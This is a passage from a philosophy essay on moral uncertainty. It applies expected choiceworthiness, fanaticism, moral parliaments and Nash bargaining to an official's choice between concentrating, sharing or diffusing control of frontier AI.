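Having Share as an option delays the switch in both cases but doesn't prevent it. With 99% credence in the survival view, the official should choose Concentrate up to a multiplier of about 4.6, Share up to about 47, and Diffuse above that. With 99% credence in the self-rule view, she should choose Diffuse up to about 174, Share up to about 926, and Concentrate above that. Dividing the credence in the minority view by 100 raises all these thresholds about a hundredfold, so a view with any credence above zero can still decide the choice if the multiplier is large enough.

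### Total views in large populations

In real disputes about the long-term future, the view with enormous stakes is usually one that adds up everyone's wellbeing. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, call this the Total View and examine what happens when someone is unsure whether to accept it. Its rivals include the Average View, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, and person-affecting views, which count only people who already exist, or who will exist whatever anyone decides.

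Greaves and Ord consider a choice between a safe policy and a risky one that makes life slightly better for people now but adds a small chance of extinction. On the Total View, the safe policy's advantage grows in proportion to the number of people who might live later. On each rival view that favours the risky policy, that policy's advantage has a fixed upper limit. The ratio between the stakes therefore grows without limit as that number grows, and any credence in the Total View above zero is eventually enough to favour the safe policy. They call this overpowering.

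They then ask whether this would happen with realistic numbers. In their example, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people per century, each living a hundred years. People alive now can give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The expected gain equals 700 million lives, and the sacrifice equals 7 million. The case for the sacrifice on the Total View is therefore 99 times as strong as the case against it on a person-affecting view. Someone should make the sacrifice if her credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting view.

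Settling other planets produces a far larger ratio. Greaves and Ord suppose that reducing quality of life by 10% for a century lets people settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The ratio is then about 100 million, so a credence of about one in 100 million is enough.

Both results assume that the two views put the same value on a given benefit to someone alive today and disagree only about whether future people count too. That is a natural way to compare the views, but the results depend heavily on it. If an official normalises the views instead, overpowering becomes harder, and Greaves and Ord find that whether it still occurs depends on the details of the normalisation method.

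### Total views that disagree about permanent rule

A little credence in the Total View is not enough to justify choosing whatever makes extinction least likely, which in the running example is Concentrate. The importance of extinction grows with the size of the future, but a permanent regime also affects everyone who will ever live, so the value it loses grows at the same rate.

Suppose an official considers two total views. Both use the survival view's values for every outcome except the tolerable regime. The optimistic view gives the regime 80 points, as before, and the pessimistic view gives it 10, because the regime freezes civilization at a tenth of its potential. Concentrate beats Diffuse by 6.3 points on the optimistic view and loses by 11.9 on the pessimistic one, so it is the better choice of the two only if her credence in the optimistic view is above about 65%. If the future contains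 N times as many people as she first assumed, both margins are multiplied by N and this threshold stays the same. If Share is also available, she should choose Concentrate above about 85%, Diffuse below about 46%, and Share in between.

A huge future population can thus make views that ignore future people irrelevant without settling the dispute over AI. The official still has to judge how much of the future's value a permanent regime would lose, and she can't infer that from total views, however confident she is in them.

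Critical-level views make the answer even less certain. On these views, adding a person to the world is good only if her life is better than some set level. Greaves and Ord show that several such views combine into one whose level is the average of theirs, weighted by credence. For example, 40% credence in the Total View, which sets the level at zero, and 10% in a view that sets it at 20 units of lifetime wellbeing have the same effect as 50% in a single view that sets it at 4. If each life under a tolerable regime were worth 3 units, it would count as a loss of 1. A regime with trillions of subjects would then be far worse than extinction, even though the official thinks those lives are four times as likely to make the world better as to make it worse. Greaves and Ord expect future lives to be good enough to avoid this reversal in their own cases, but someone considering permanent rule by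 a few has less reason to expect that.

### Two cases with extreme stakes

MacAskill and Assadi describe two kinds of theory that can determine a decision more completely than the Total View does. The first, discussed earlier with maxipok, limits how good the future can be but not how bad, so it implies that human survival is bad in expectation if the worst possible future has more than a one in 10²² chance of happening.

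The effect on the choice between Concentrate and Diffuse is just as drastic. Concentrate makes extinction 10 percentage points less likely, which on this theory is worth at most a tenth of the value of a happy future. That benefit is outweighed if Concentrate also raises the chance of the worst future by more than about one in 10²³. If the official has only 1% credence in the theory, and the rest in views that value survival as highly and ignore the worst future, the threshold is still about one in 10²¹. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so her choice would depend on a hunch about whether one ruler or many rivals are more likely to produce the worst future.

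The second kind of theory concerns the best use of resources, which might be a particular kind of blissful digital mind. On a modest theory, the best use might be ten times as valuable as typical uses, and on more extreme ones a thousand or a hundred thousand times. Suppose an official scales these theories so that they agree on how much some ordinary difference matters, such as whether one person stubs a toe today. The stakes are then much higher on the extreme theories. If she gives 10% credence to a factor of 1,000, 1% to a factor of 100,000 and 0.1% to a factor of 10 million, these theories add 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to her expected value. If the pattern continues, each further theory adds more than the one before it, so the expected value has no finite total.

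The sum would be finite only if her credence fell more than a hundredfold each time the stakes rose a hundredfold. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that such a steep fall would not be rational, given how little anyone knows about the best possible uses of resources. Physics limits how much value any one theory can assign to a finite amount of matter, but not how extreme theories can be. If Concentrate and Diffuse each have some chance of leading to the best use, both have infinite expected value and the official can't compare them. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that this way of putting theories on one scale gives too much weight to extreme views.

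Absolute prohibitions cause a similar breakdown. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that a theory that forbids murder without exception can naturally be interpreted as making murder infinitely wrong. If an official gives a little credence to a view on which helping anyone gain permanent power is infinitely wrong, and a little to one on which risking human extinction is, then every option scores minus infinity, because every option carries some chance of both. Some number systems can rank infinite quantities and would give her an answer, but then a small credence in an infinitely demanding theory would outweigh any finite consideration.

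### Attempts to avoid fanaticism

Defenders of expected choiceworthiness often reply that fanaticism is a problem for every theory of choice under uncertainty, so they can use whatever solution decision theorists find. Baker doubts that the known solutions also work for moral uncertainty.

#### Limits on value

If every moral theory had upper and lower limits on value that weren't too far apart, no theory could have astronomical stakes. But an official can't impose such limits on the theories she finds credible. The Total View has no such limits, because one more happy person adds as much value in a crowded universe as in an empty one, so she would have to give it no credence. Baker quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who observes that the wellbeing of one more orphan matters as much as that of the orphans already counted.

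Theories on which value doesn't simply add up may not help much either. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that the earlier point about a ceiling on value in a universe full of aliens holds more widely. When there are enough people whom a choice can't affect, many of these theories rank options in nearly the same way as additive theories. The Average View, for instance, comes to resemble a critical-level view. They argue that the real world may contain enough unaffected people, in the past and elsewhere, for this to matter in practice.

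The official could instead put the limit into her own decision rule. Baker considers a rule that replaces each theory's score x with 100 × tanh(x/100), which levels off at 100 and −100, and then takes the expected value. Suppose she has 99.999% credence in a moderate theory that scores one act 10 and another 5, and 0.001% credence in a theory that scores them 5 and 1,000,000. Without the limit, the second act has the higher expected value, about 15 compared with 10. With it, the score of 1,000,000 becomes 100, and the first act has the higher expected value, about 10 compared with 5.

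This solution seems less appealing when two theories both have a lot at stake. In another of Baker's cases, one act scores 100,000 on a theory with 49% credence and nothing on a theory with 51%. A second act scores nothing on the first theory and 10,000 on the second. The curve turns both large scores into 100, so the official should choose the second act, even though its large score was originally only a tenth of the first act's and the two credences are almost equal.

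The running example gives a worse result if the suffering view's values are multiplied by 1,000. Concentrate then scores −52,500 and Diffuse −12,000, but the curve turns both into −100, which makes the options equally bad on the suffering view. The choice then depends only on the survival view, which favours Concentrate, even if the official has 90% credence in the suffering view. A cap that prevents an improbable view from determining the choice also removes a probable view's influence when the stakes are highest.

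Baker adds that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to use such a cap. If they weigh the capped and uncapped rules by how much is at stake on each, the uncapped rule has far more at stake, so fanaticism returns in the choice between rules. They can avoid this by holding that a person unsure about decision rules should follow the correct one. Baker leaves this option open, but it fits poorly with a project meant to help people who don't know which theory is correct.

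#### Risk aversion

The squared-probability rule reduces the influence of improbable good outcomes. An official with 1% credence in the survival view and 99% in the self-rule view would need to multiply the survival view's values by about 34,400, instead of 341, for Concentrate to beat Diffuse. The rule only raises the threshold, so a large enough multiplier still makes Concentrate win.

Risk aversion helps when the enormous stakes are gains, but it makes the problem worse when they are losses. A cautious chooser gives extra weight to the worst case, and for an official with 1% credence in the suffering view, the worst case is always that this view is true. Diffuse now beats Concentrate at a multiplier of about 7.7 instead of 15.4. To keep unlikely theories from deciding her choice in both situations, she would have to be risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses.

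#### Ignoring small probabilities

Another proposal is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. It doesn't apply to the cases that matter most here, because few people would call a 1% credence negligible. Greaves and Ord think that an honest inquirer should probably have at least that much credence in the Total View or a critical-level view, because every rival faces many objections.

Even for smaller probabilities, the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. In the earlier calculation, a thousand holders of powerful AI each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. An official who ignored every probability of 0.1% or less would ignore all thousand risks, though together they come to about 63%. Ignoring only the extreme best and worst results of each option, up to some total probability, avoids this problem. But it still implies that a gamble with a tiny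 chance of doom and a near certainty of winning a penny is as good as a guaranteed penny, or that the chance of doom matters only as a tiebreaker.

Some philosophers would ignore a possibility only if they know it to be false, which seems sensible when a stranger claims magical powers. Baker replies that nobody knows that every high-stakes moral theory is false. For any theory, there is another that gives the same verdicts for the same reasons but makes everything a million times more important. Ordinary moral argument can't distinguish the two, because it works by comparing verdicts and reasons. Someone may find the inflated version absurd without knowing that it is false.

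#### Normalising

Normalisation stops enormous stakes from deciding the answer. If an official normalises by variance over the three options, she gets the same result whether she first multiplies the suffering view's values by 15 or by 15 million. When she weighs that view against the survival view, Diffuse comes out better than Concentrate only if her credence in the suffering view is close to 50%.

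Baker rejects this solution because it also removes differences in stakes that ought to count. Baker's example is a person with equal credence in Singer's demanding view of what people owe to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. Normalisation gives the two views equal influence. Most people would think she should put much more of her time and money into helping the poor than into bowling, because far more is at stake if Singer is right.

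MacAskill and colleagues, who would normalise only theories that can't be compared, could answer that Singer's view and Dudeism can be compared, at least roughly. That answers the example, but it gives up normalisation as a general cure for overpowering, because the Total View and a person-affecting view are also comparable and overpowering occurs between them. Baker concludes that expected choiceworthiness looks worse compared with methods that don't multiply credence by stakes, such as a moral parliament, in which a theory's number of delegates limits its power.

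### Whether to accept fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that people should accept the uncomfortable conclusion. His main example is a choice between two donations of $2,000. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other will fund research that has perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of letting infinitely many blissful minds exist in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value, though Wilkinson admits that choosing it goes against his own intuition.

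He gives two kinds of reply. One is that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. This is a good reason to distrust a strong feeling about one chance in 10¹⁰⁰, but it doesn't show that the feeling is wrong.

The other reply is that rejecting fanaticism creates problems of its own. Most people would think a 99% chance of saving ten million lives better than a certainty of saving one million. Each further trade multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99, and looks as attractive as the last. After a thousand trades, the chance of saving anyone is about 0.004%. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), by Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas, shows that everyone has three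 options in a case like this. A person can accept the final gamble, refuse one of the trades and so pass up an enormous gain to avoid a small extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Wilkinson thinks the remaining costs are more serious. A person who rejects fanaticism must either rank gambles differently in pairs that have the same structure or let arbitrarily small differences in probability decide her ranking. Her rankings will also depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as how people lived in ancient Egypt. She will often have to refuse to rank two options even though she knows how she would rank them if she learned more.

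Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, takes a middle position. He points out that real choices, such as whether to vote or work to prevent extinction, usually involve a slight shift in an already substantial probability rather than a tiny chance of something wonderful. Capping value or ignoring extreme results doesn't help much in these cases. Someone who caps value and thinks a very good future is already likely will still prefer a tiny cut in extinction risk to saving a life for certain, because one more life adds almost nothing to a world near the cap.

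A person might always refuse to give up a sure improvement for a one-in-1,000 shift in the probability of something much better. Tarsney proves that this policy is incoherent. Imagine 1,000 equally likely states of the world, each of which would bring her 1,001 good years. She accepts an offer of one more year in every state except the first, where she loses 1,000 years. Under her rule this is an improvement, because the large loss has a probability of only one in 1,000. She then accepts the same offer for the second state, and so on. After 1,000 such offers she has 1,000 years in every state, one fewer than she began with.

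Tarsney thinks rationality may leave a decision-maker free to choose either way in such cases, rather than require her to be fanatical, provided she keeps track of her earlier choices and stops before the sequence leaves her worse off for certain. This would let an official deciding about AI disregard an improbable theory with huge stakes, but it would give her no reason to condemn a colleague who follows it.

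Greaves and Ord separate reasonable from unreasonable bets on unlikely outcomes by comparing insurance with Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment of Bostrom's. People reasonably insure their homes although the chance of a claim is well under 1%. But they wouldn't hand their wallet to an unarmed stranger who promised to use secret powers to reward them with any amount of good they named. Greaves and Ord think that acting on a modest credence in the Total View to reduce extinction risk is more like insurance, because the credence isn't absurdly small and the advice isn't repugnant. They allow that some readers will take overpowering as a reason to reject the expected-value approach. Their comparison is less reassuring for Concentrate, since putting permanent power within a few people's reach is a far greater sacrifice than paying an insurance premium.

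### A test for domination

To find out whether one theory's stakes are deciding her answer, an official should first drop the theory. If the best option stays the same, the theory isn't deciding the answer. If it changes, she should multiply and divide the theory's scale by 10 and by 100, and then do the same with her credence in the theory. The table shows the results for the suffering view, with the rest of her credence in the survival view.

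| Credence in the suffering view | Scale × 1 | Scale × 10 | Scale × 100 | Scale × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Concentrate | Concentrate | Share | Diffuse |
| 1% | Concentrate | Share | Diffuse | Diffuse |
| 10% | Share | Diffuse | Diffuse | Diffuse |

Each row shows how the best option changes with the scale. With 1% credence, it moves from one extreme to the other as the scale goes from 1 to 100. Unless she has a reason to rule out most of that range, her answer depends on a number she has more or less made up. Each column shows how the best option changes with credence. At a scale of 1,000, Diffuse wins in every row, and it would keep winning until her credence fell below about 0.05%. A verdict is dominated when it depends on how large she assumes the theory's stakes to be but hardly responds to how likely she thinks the theory is.

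The case for Share in the earlier example does fairly well by this test. An official with 80% credence in the survival view and 20% in the self-rule view chooses Share on the shared scale. Share stays best if she halves or doubles the self-rule view's values, but not if she triples them. Because the two views differ only about permanent regimes, she has some reason to think the right multiplier is below three.

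Her answer becomes much less secure if she moves 1% of her credence to the suffering view. Share remains best while the multiplier on the stakes she first gave that view is below about 21, and Diffuse is best above that. At a multiplier of 1,000, Diffuse would remain best until her credence in the suffering view fell to about 0.02%. To defend Diffuse on these grounds, she would need an argument for the multiplier, such as an estimate of how many beings would suffer under a cruel regime and how intensely. Without one, she can conclude only that Share is best if the multiplier is below about 21.

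## Letting moral theories vote and bargain

Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory with enormous stakes can determine a choice. In a moral parliament, a theory's power depends only on a person's credence in it. She imagines a parliament where each theory she finds credible has delegates in proportion to that credence. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide.

### From a metaphor to a procedure

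In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, a blog post about his work with Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) described the parliament as "a kind of metaphor" that seemed roughly right. He imagined a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in moral egoism, the theory that people should pursue their own interests. Her parliament would mostly let her live selfishly. But the utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues in return for support on the one they think most important, so she might donate part of her income to research on existential risk.

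Bostrom said that delegates shouldn't blackmail one another, but that he had no full account of what this ruled out and no rule for setting the agenda. His comment is reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, turned the sketch into a procedure:

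1. The person gives each theory delegates in proportion to her credence, for example one per percentage point.
2. The delegates negotiate in the belief that a lottery will settle the matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. They can trade votes, propose new options or agree to back a compromise.
3. They vote, and the option with the most votes wins.

The delegates believe they are using proportional chances voting. Real politicians would soon notice that no lottery ever took place, but the delegates are imaginary, so a person can suppose that they don't know this.

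The pretence gives large groups a reason to compromise. If 51 of 100 delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, they could ignore the other 49. If they expect a lottery, each opposing vote adds a one per cent chance of a result they dislike, so they gain by offering something in exchange for that vote. The option with the most votes still wins in the end, so the person never does something that almost all her delegates reject just because a lottery picked it.

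In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare counts, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in an absolute ban on pork. Her favourite theory recommends the pie, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. They expect her parliament to choose the curry. Only 30 of the 100 delegates think it permissible, but none strongly opposes it, while 60 strongly oppose the pie and 10 the linguine.

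Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and every voting system has defects. Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying the moral parliament might be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

### Seventy delegates and thirty

Suppose that an official has 70% credence in the survival view and 30% in the self-rule view. If the delegates make no deal, 70 vote for Concentrate and 30 for Diffuse, and they expect a lottery with those odds. On the survival view the lottery is worth

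0.7 × 78.0 + 0.3 × 71.7 = 76.1,

and on the self-rule view it is worth 47.0. Share is worth 76.6 and 53.6. Both groups gain by agreeing on Share, so all 100 delegates vote for it. Without the pretended lottery, the 70 survival delegates could pass Concentrate, worth 78.0 to them, without anyone's help.

Both groups of delegates prefer Share to the lottery when the survival delegates hold between about 40% and 78% of the seats. On the shared scale, expected choiceworthiness recommends Share when credence in the survival view is between 64% and 90%. With 50% credence in each view, the parliament therefore chooses Share, while expected choiceworthiness recommends Diffuse. They differ because the parliament doesn't account for how much more the self-rule view has at stake. Normalising by variance also disregards this gap, and its range of 35% to 74% is much closer to the parliament's.

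The parliament's answer is less clear outside its range. With 80 survival delegates and 20 for self-rule, the survival delegates prefer the lottery to Share for certain, but they would still accept a partial deal in which some of them join all 20 self-rule delegates in voting for Share. Both groups gain if between 14 and 69 survival delegates switch. Concentrate still has the most votes if fewer than 30 switch, and Share wins if more than 30 do. The official's decision therefore depends on how hard her imaginary delegates bargain, which the procedure doesn't specify.

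It also has to assume that delegates keep their promises. The table shows how much each group in the 70–30 parliament values the expected lottery, depending on who votes for Share.

| Who votes for Share | Survival view | Self-rule view |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 76.6 | 53.6 |
| Survival delegates only | 75.1 | 56.2 |
| Self-rule delegates only | 77.6 | 44.4 |
| Neither group | 76.1 | 47.0 |

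The two groups face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by voting for its own favourite whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than under the deal. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes a similar failure in a model where groups take turns to vote under proportional chances. No cooperation emerges, because each of two minority groups can vote for its own favourite and leave the other to vote for the second-best option. An official can avoid this by stipulating that promises are binding, just as she already stipulates that the delegates believe in the lottery.

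### What high stakes can buy

In the parliament, an improbable theory can't win by assigning higher stakes to the choice. Suppose an official has 99 survival delegates and one delegate for the suffering view. The single delegate can offer to vote for Share instead of Diffuse if some survival delegates also vote for Share. The survival delegates would let at most three of their group switch, so Concentrate still wins with at least 96 votes. Multiplying the suffering view's values by a million doesn't change this, because its delegate still has only one vote to trade. Under expected choiceworthiness, multiplying them by about 47 is enough to make Diffuse the best option.

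Stakes can still matter when the parliament has several decisions to make. A delegate who cares much more about one issue can trade away votes on the others, as Bostrom's utilitarians do. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) builds a similar idea into an algorithm. Each theory gets the same voting budget for a series of choices, and its votes count in proportion to credence. Theories can save their votes for the choices that matter most to them, but the outcome may be one that every theory ranks below some alternative.

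When there is only one decision with two options, delegates have nothing to trade. A commenter in the LessWrong thread gives an example in which one theory ranks A far below B and a slightly more probable theory ranks A slightly above B, so the parliament chooses A. In the running example, if Share is unavailable and the official has 51% credence in the survival view, Concentrate wins by two votes, no matter how terrible permanent rule is on the self-rule view.

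Commenters proposed adding dummy bills that never take effect, so that delegates always have something to trade, or having delegates negotiate before they know which decisions they will face. Either change would let the stakes affect the result by comparing this choice with others, and the result would depend on which other choices the official had in mind.

### Maximising the product of the gains

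Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and use a standard model of bargaining from economics, the solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash. Each theory has a disagreement point, which is the value it would get if talks failed. For two theories, the best option A is the one that maximises

(u₁(A) − d₁)ᵖ × (u₂(A) − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ,

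where u₁(A) and u₂(A) are A's values on the two theories, d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement points, and p is the credence in the first theory. The options include lotteries, and no theory may end up below its disagreement point.

If each view's disagreement point is its worst option (71.7 on the survival view and 40.5 on the self-rule view), Share gains 4.9 points on the first and 13.1 on the second. With 70% credence in the survival view, Share's weighted product of gains is 4.9 to the power 0.7 times 13.1 to the power 0.3, or about 6.6, compared with about 5.0 for the 70–30 lottery between Concentrate and Diffuse. No mixture of options beats Share when credence in the survival view is between about 40% and 78%, the same range as in the parliament.

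If the official multiplies every value on the self-rule view by 1,000, all the products grow by the same factor and keep their order. The method therefore needs no exchange rate between theories. It favours compromise because maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. A logarithm rises steeply near zero and slowly after that, so a large gain on one theory can hardly make up for a tiny gain on another.

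Greaves points out in the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that bargaining changes nothing when there are only two options and the disagreement point is a lottery with odds equal to the credences. Under this method, someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is fine and thinks it 10% likely to be seriously wrong should eat meat with 90% probability. The method also gives almost no guidance if she has any credence in a theory on which all options are equally good. That theory gains nothing from any option, so the product of the theories' gains is always zero.

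The 2019 draft tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. The published article, as quoted in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025), considers it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. The strongest point in its favour is that it resists fanaticism, though not completely. If failed talks would be disastrous according to a theory with 99% credence but almost harmless according to one with 1%, the first theory bargains from a weak position and the second can get its way.

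### If the talks fail

In a real negotiation, circumstances usually determine what happens if the parties can't agree. If a union and an employer can't agree, for example, there is a strike. Because the delegates here are imaginary, an official has to choose what would happen if they didn't agree, which is called the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several disagreement points, and the table applies the Nash formula to the running example using some of them. Where the formula recommends a lottery, the table lists the most probable option as the official's choice.

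| If talks fail, each view gets | Weight on each view | Diffuse wins below | Concentrate wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst of the three options | Credence | 20% | 89% |
| A lottery by credence between the extremes | Equal | 26% | 84% |
| A lottery by credence between the extremes | Credence | 30% | 78% |
| Extinction | Credence | 69% | 94% |
| Diffuse | Any | 100% | Never |

The last row follows from the rule that no theory may end up below its disagreement point. Diffuse is the best option on the self-rule view, so if it is also the disagreement point, any other option would be worse on that view. An official who thinks open access is what happens when nobody acts would therefore choose Diffuse unless certain of the survival view. If a single agency already controlled frontier AI, the same reasoning would favour Concentrate even at 1% credence in the survival view.

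Commenters in the LessWrong thread argue that a lottery by credence goes naturally with equal weights, since the lottery already gives the more probable theory its advantage. From a neutral starting point such as the worst options, that advantage has to come from the weights. This is a good reason to prefer the second row of the table to the third, but it doesn't help us choose between the second row and the last. The principle that nobody should lose by bargaining seems fair when people own what they bargain with, but it is harder to see why a moral theory should have a claim on the way things happen to be.

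### Dividing a budget

Some philanthropists who are unsure what matters most divide their money among causes in proportion to their credence in the moral views that support each one. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant defend this practice with a market model. Each moral theory has a representative, who starts with a share of a person's resources equal to her credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as their theories recommend, or trade with each other when both sides gain.

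In one of their cases, Jane has a fortune to give away. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming pills does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse holds. If the theories use the same scale, she maximizes expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to deworming. In the market model the representatives have nothing to trade, so 60% goes to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

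Representatives can also trade by agreeing to spend the money on something else. Suppose Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence, which favours contraception. If each theory's representative spends half the money on its favoured cause, the two efforts cancel out and score 0 on both theories. Spending everything on malaria nets scores 3 on both. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among trades like this using the Nash formula with equal weights, and treat the proportional split as the disagreement point, the outcome if no trade is agreed.

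The approach suits a ministry with $10 million to spend on the risks of AI. With credences of 70% and 30% in two moral theories, it could put $7 million into defences against engineered diseases and $3 million into courts and watchdogs that could resist a seizure of power. Each project would do some good without undoing the other.

Control of frontier AI doesn't divide this way. If a government kept seven of ten equally capable models secret and let anyone download the other three, people who wanted to misuse AI would use those three. The result would be close to Diffuse, with little of the safety sought under the survival view. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a similar case in which ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Someone unsure how much canaries matter could use half his bricks on each shaft, but the loose bricks would kill all the animals,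 which is the worst result on every theory.

For choices that can't be split, they propose a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals its credence. The representatives can still agree in advance on what they will do if they win. In the running example, they would mostly settle on Share when the credences are 70% and 30%. If Concentrate and Diffuse were the only options, they would have nothing to agree on, and the draw would decide. Another version avoids the draw by choosing whichever option is most likely to win it. With two options, that means following the theory with more credence and ignoring the stakes. The three philosophers disagree about whether drawing lots is acceptable when one theory forbids killing and the other requires it.

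*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), an earlier defence of internal bargaining, relies on repeated decisions to protect the weaker theory. A theory with 60% credence could insist on eating meat tonight, but the other theory would then refuse to cooperate later, when the first might need its help. The stronger theory therefore has a reason to show restraint. This protection is weakest for a choice that could lead to permanent rule. Once a regime controls everything, the official has few decisions left to make, so the survival view would lose little later by refusing a deal now and has little to offer in return for one.

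Plant also notices that the model cannot account for learning. Each representative is certain of its theory, so further study of ethics matters to it only if it would gain or lose seats as a result. If the self-rule representatives feared that more study would reduce their share, they would oppose it. By contrast, a person facing an irreversible choice often has good reason to wait and think, and calculations of expected choiceworthiness can include the value of waiting.

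### Cycles and bundles

Majority votes between pairs of options can go in a circle, as Ursula's trades did. The table gives Newberry and Ord's example with the three AI options in place of their lettered options. Each theory has a third of the delegates.

| Option | First theory | Second theory | Third theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | Best | Worst | Second |
| Share | Second | Best | Worst |
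| Diffuse | Worst | Second | Best |

The first theory might be the survival view, the second might value checks on power above all, and the third might hold that a cartel of a few projects is worse than a single accountable controller. Two thirds of the delegates prefer Concentrate to Share, two thirds prefer Share to Diffuse, and two thirds prefer Diffuse to Concentrate. If the parliament votes on one pair and then matches the winner against the remaining option, the remaining option always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes decides the outcome.

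Putting all three options on one ballot stops anyone from choosing the order, but the official's preferences between pairs remain circular. Newberry and Ord consider this circularity an almost unavoidable consequence of rejecting fanaticism, for the reasons Beckstead gives.

An official faces a similar difficulty in deciding how many choices to put before the parliament at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund preventing extinction or helping homeless people. The table gives the value of each combination under utilitarianism, then under common-sense morality.

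| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction prevention | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny makes the choices separately, the Nash formula selects a coin flip for each, which is worth 0 on both theories. If she makes them together, it selects letting two die and funding extinction prevention, which is worth 9 on both. This combination includes each theory's preferred option on the issue where that theory assigns higher stakes.

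Voting on AI together with another issue can reverse the choice about AI. Suppose Share is unavailable and the official, with 70% credence in the survival view, must also vote on a law to inspect biology laboratories. The law adds 20 points on the survival view and subtracts 2 on the self-rule view. In separate votes, the 70 survival delegates pass both Concentrate and the law. In a joint vote, the delegates' disagreement point is a lottery on each issue, worth 90.1 in total on the survival view and 45.6 on the self-rule view. Diffuse together with the law is worth 91.7 and 60.2 respectively, so both groups prefer it to the lotteries. With equal weights, the Nash formula gives that package a probability of about 79%, and the official chooses Diffuse.

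Considering all of life's decisions at once would remove the arbitrariness, but nobody can do that. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can settle both her choices in one decision, so she should consider them together. This seems right for an individual facing a few choices. It gives less guidance to a government, where what a minister can decide today depends on which bills her colleagues have brought forward. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness on a shared scale avoids this problem when the issues are independent, because the best combination is then the best choice on each issue.

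### Compromises that a lottery would beat

Share lies above the line that joins the two extremes, but critics of expected choiceworthiness often want a method that can also recommend a compromise below that line. Newberry and Ord consider two options that are each excellent on one theory and barely conscionable on the other. They find it intuitive that an option that is tolerable on both theories would be more appropriate than either, and they object that expected choiceworthiness can never recommend such an option when it falls below the line.

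Suppose again that Share scored 74 on the survival view, just below the line. A lottery with a 38% chance of Concentrate and a 62% chance of Diffuse is worth 74.1 on the survival view and 54.0 on the self-rule view, while Share would be worth 74 and 53.6. Share would then be worse than the lottery on both views, so choosing it would break the weak Pareto principle, which *Accounting for Context* (2026) lists among the basic requirements on a method for moral uncertainty. Under this principle, if every theory ranks one action below another, the method must too.

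Newberry and Ord's procedure wouldn't select this weaker version of Share either, at least if the delegates care only about expected value. However the seats are split, at least one group would prefer the lottery by credence to a compromise below the line, so it would refuse the deal. The compromise would win under the Nash formula if lotteries were excluded and the disagreement point were each view's worst option, because only Share would then offer both views a gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt include lotteries, so in their version a mixture of the extremes wins.

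Many people would still refuse to draw lots. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that someone who wants to split a donation between poverty and animal welfare would rarely be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum, but the Nash formula treats the two options as equally good if the benefits grow in proportion to the money. They see this as a reason to prefer expected choiceworthiness. In their view, either the benefits of further spending diminish, which would justify splitting without any special rule, or the wish to split is a mistake.

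Risk aversion can also explain a dislike of lotteries. If the delegates apply the squared-probability rule to the lottery, they prefer the weaker version of Share whenever the survival view has between about 22% and 60% of the seats. An official who accepts that rule has a reason to choose a compromise below the line, but she must also accept it in other decisions, including those where it gives improbable disasters more weight.

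No government is likely to settle the control of AI by drawing lots, and a citizen who lost everything in the draw would not be consoled by the odds. If a lottery is unavailable, no option open to the official is better than the weaker version of Share on every view, so the weak Pareto principle gives her no reason to reject it. If a lottery is available and she still refuses it, she should check the values she gave the outcomes. If she would not accept a 38% risk of a permanent regime, she probably thinks that regime is worse than the value she gave it implies.

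## How many people should hold power

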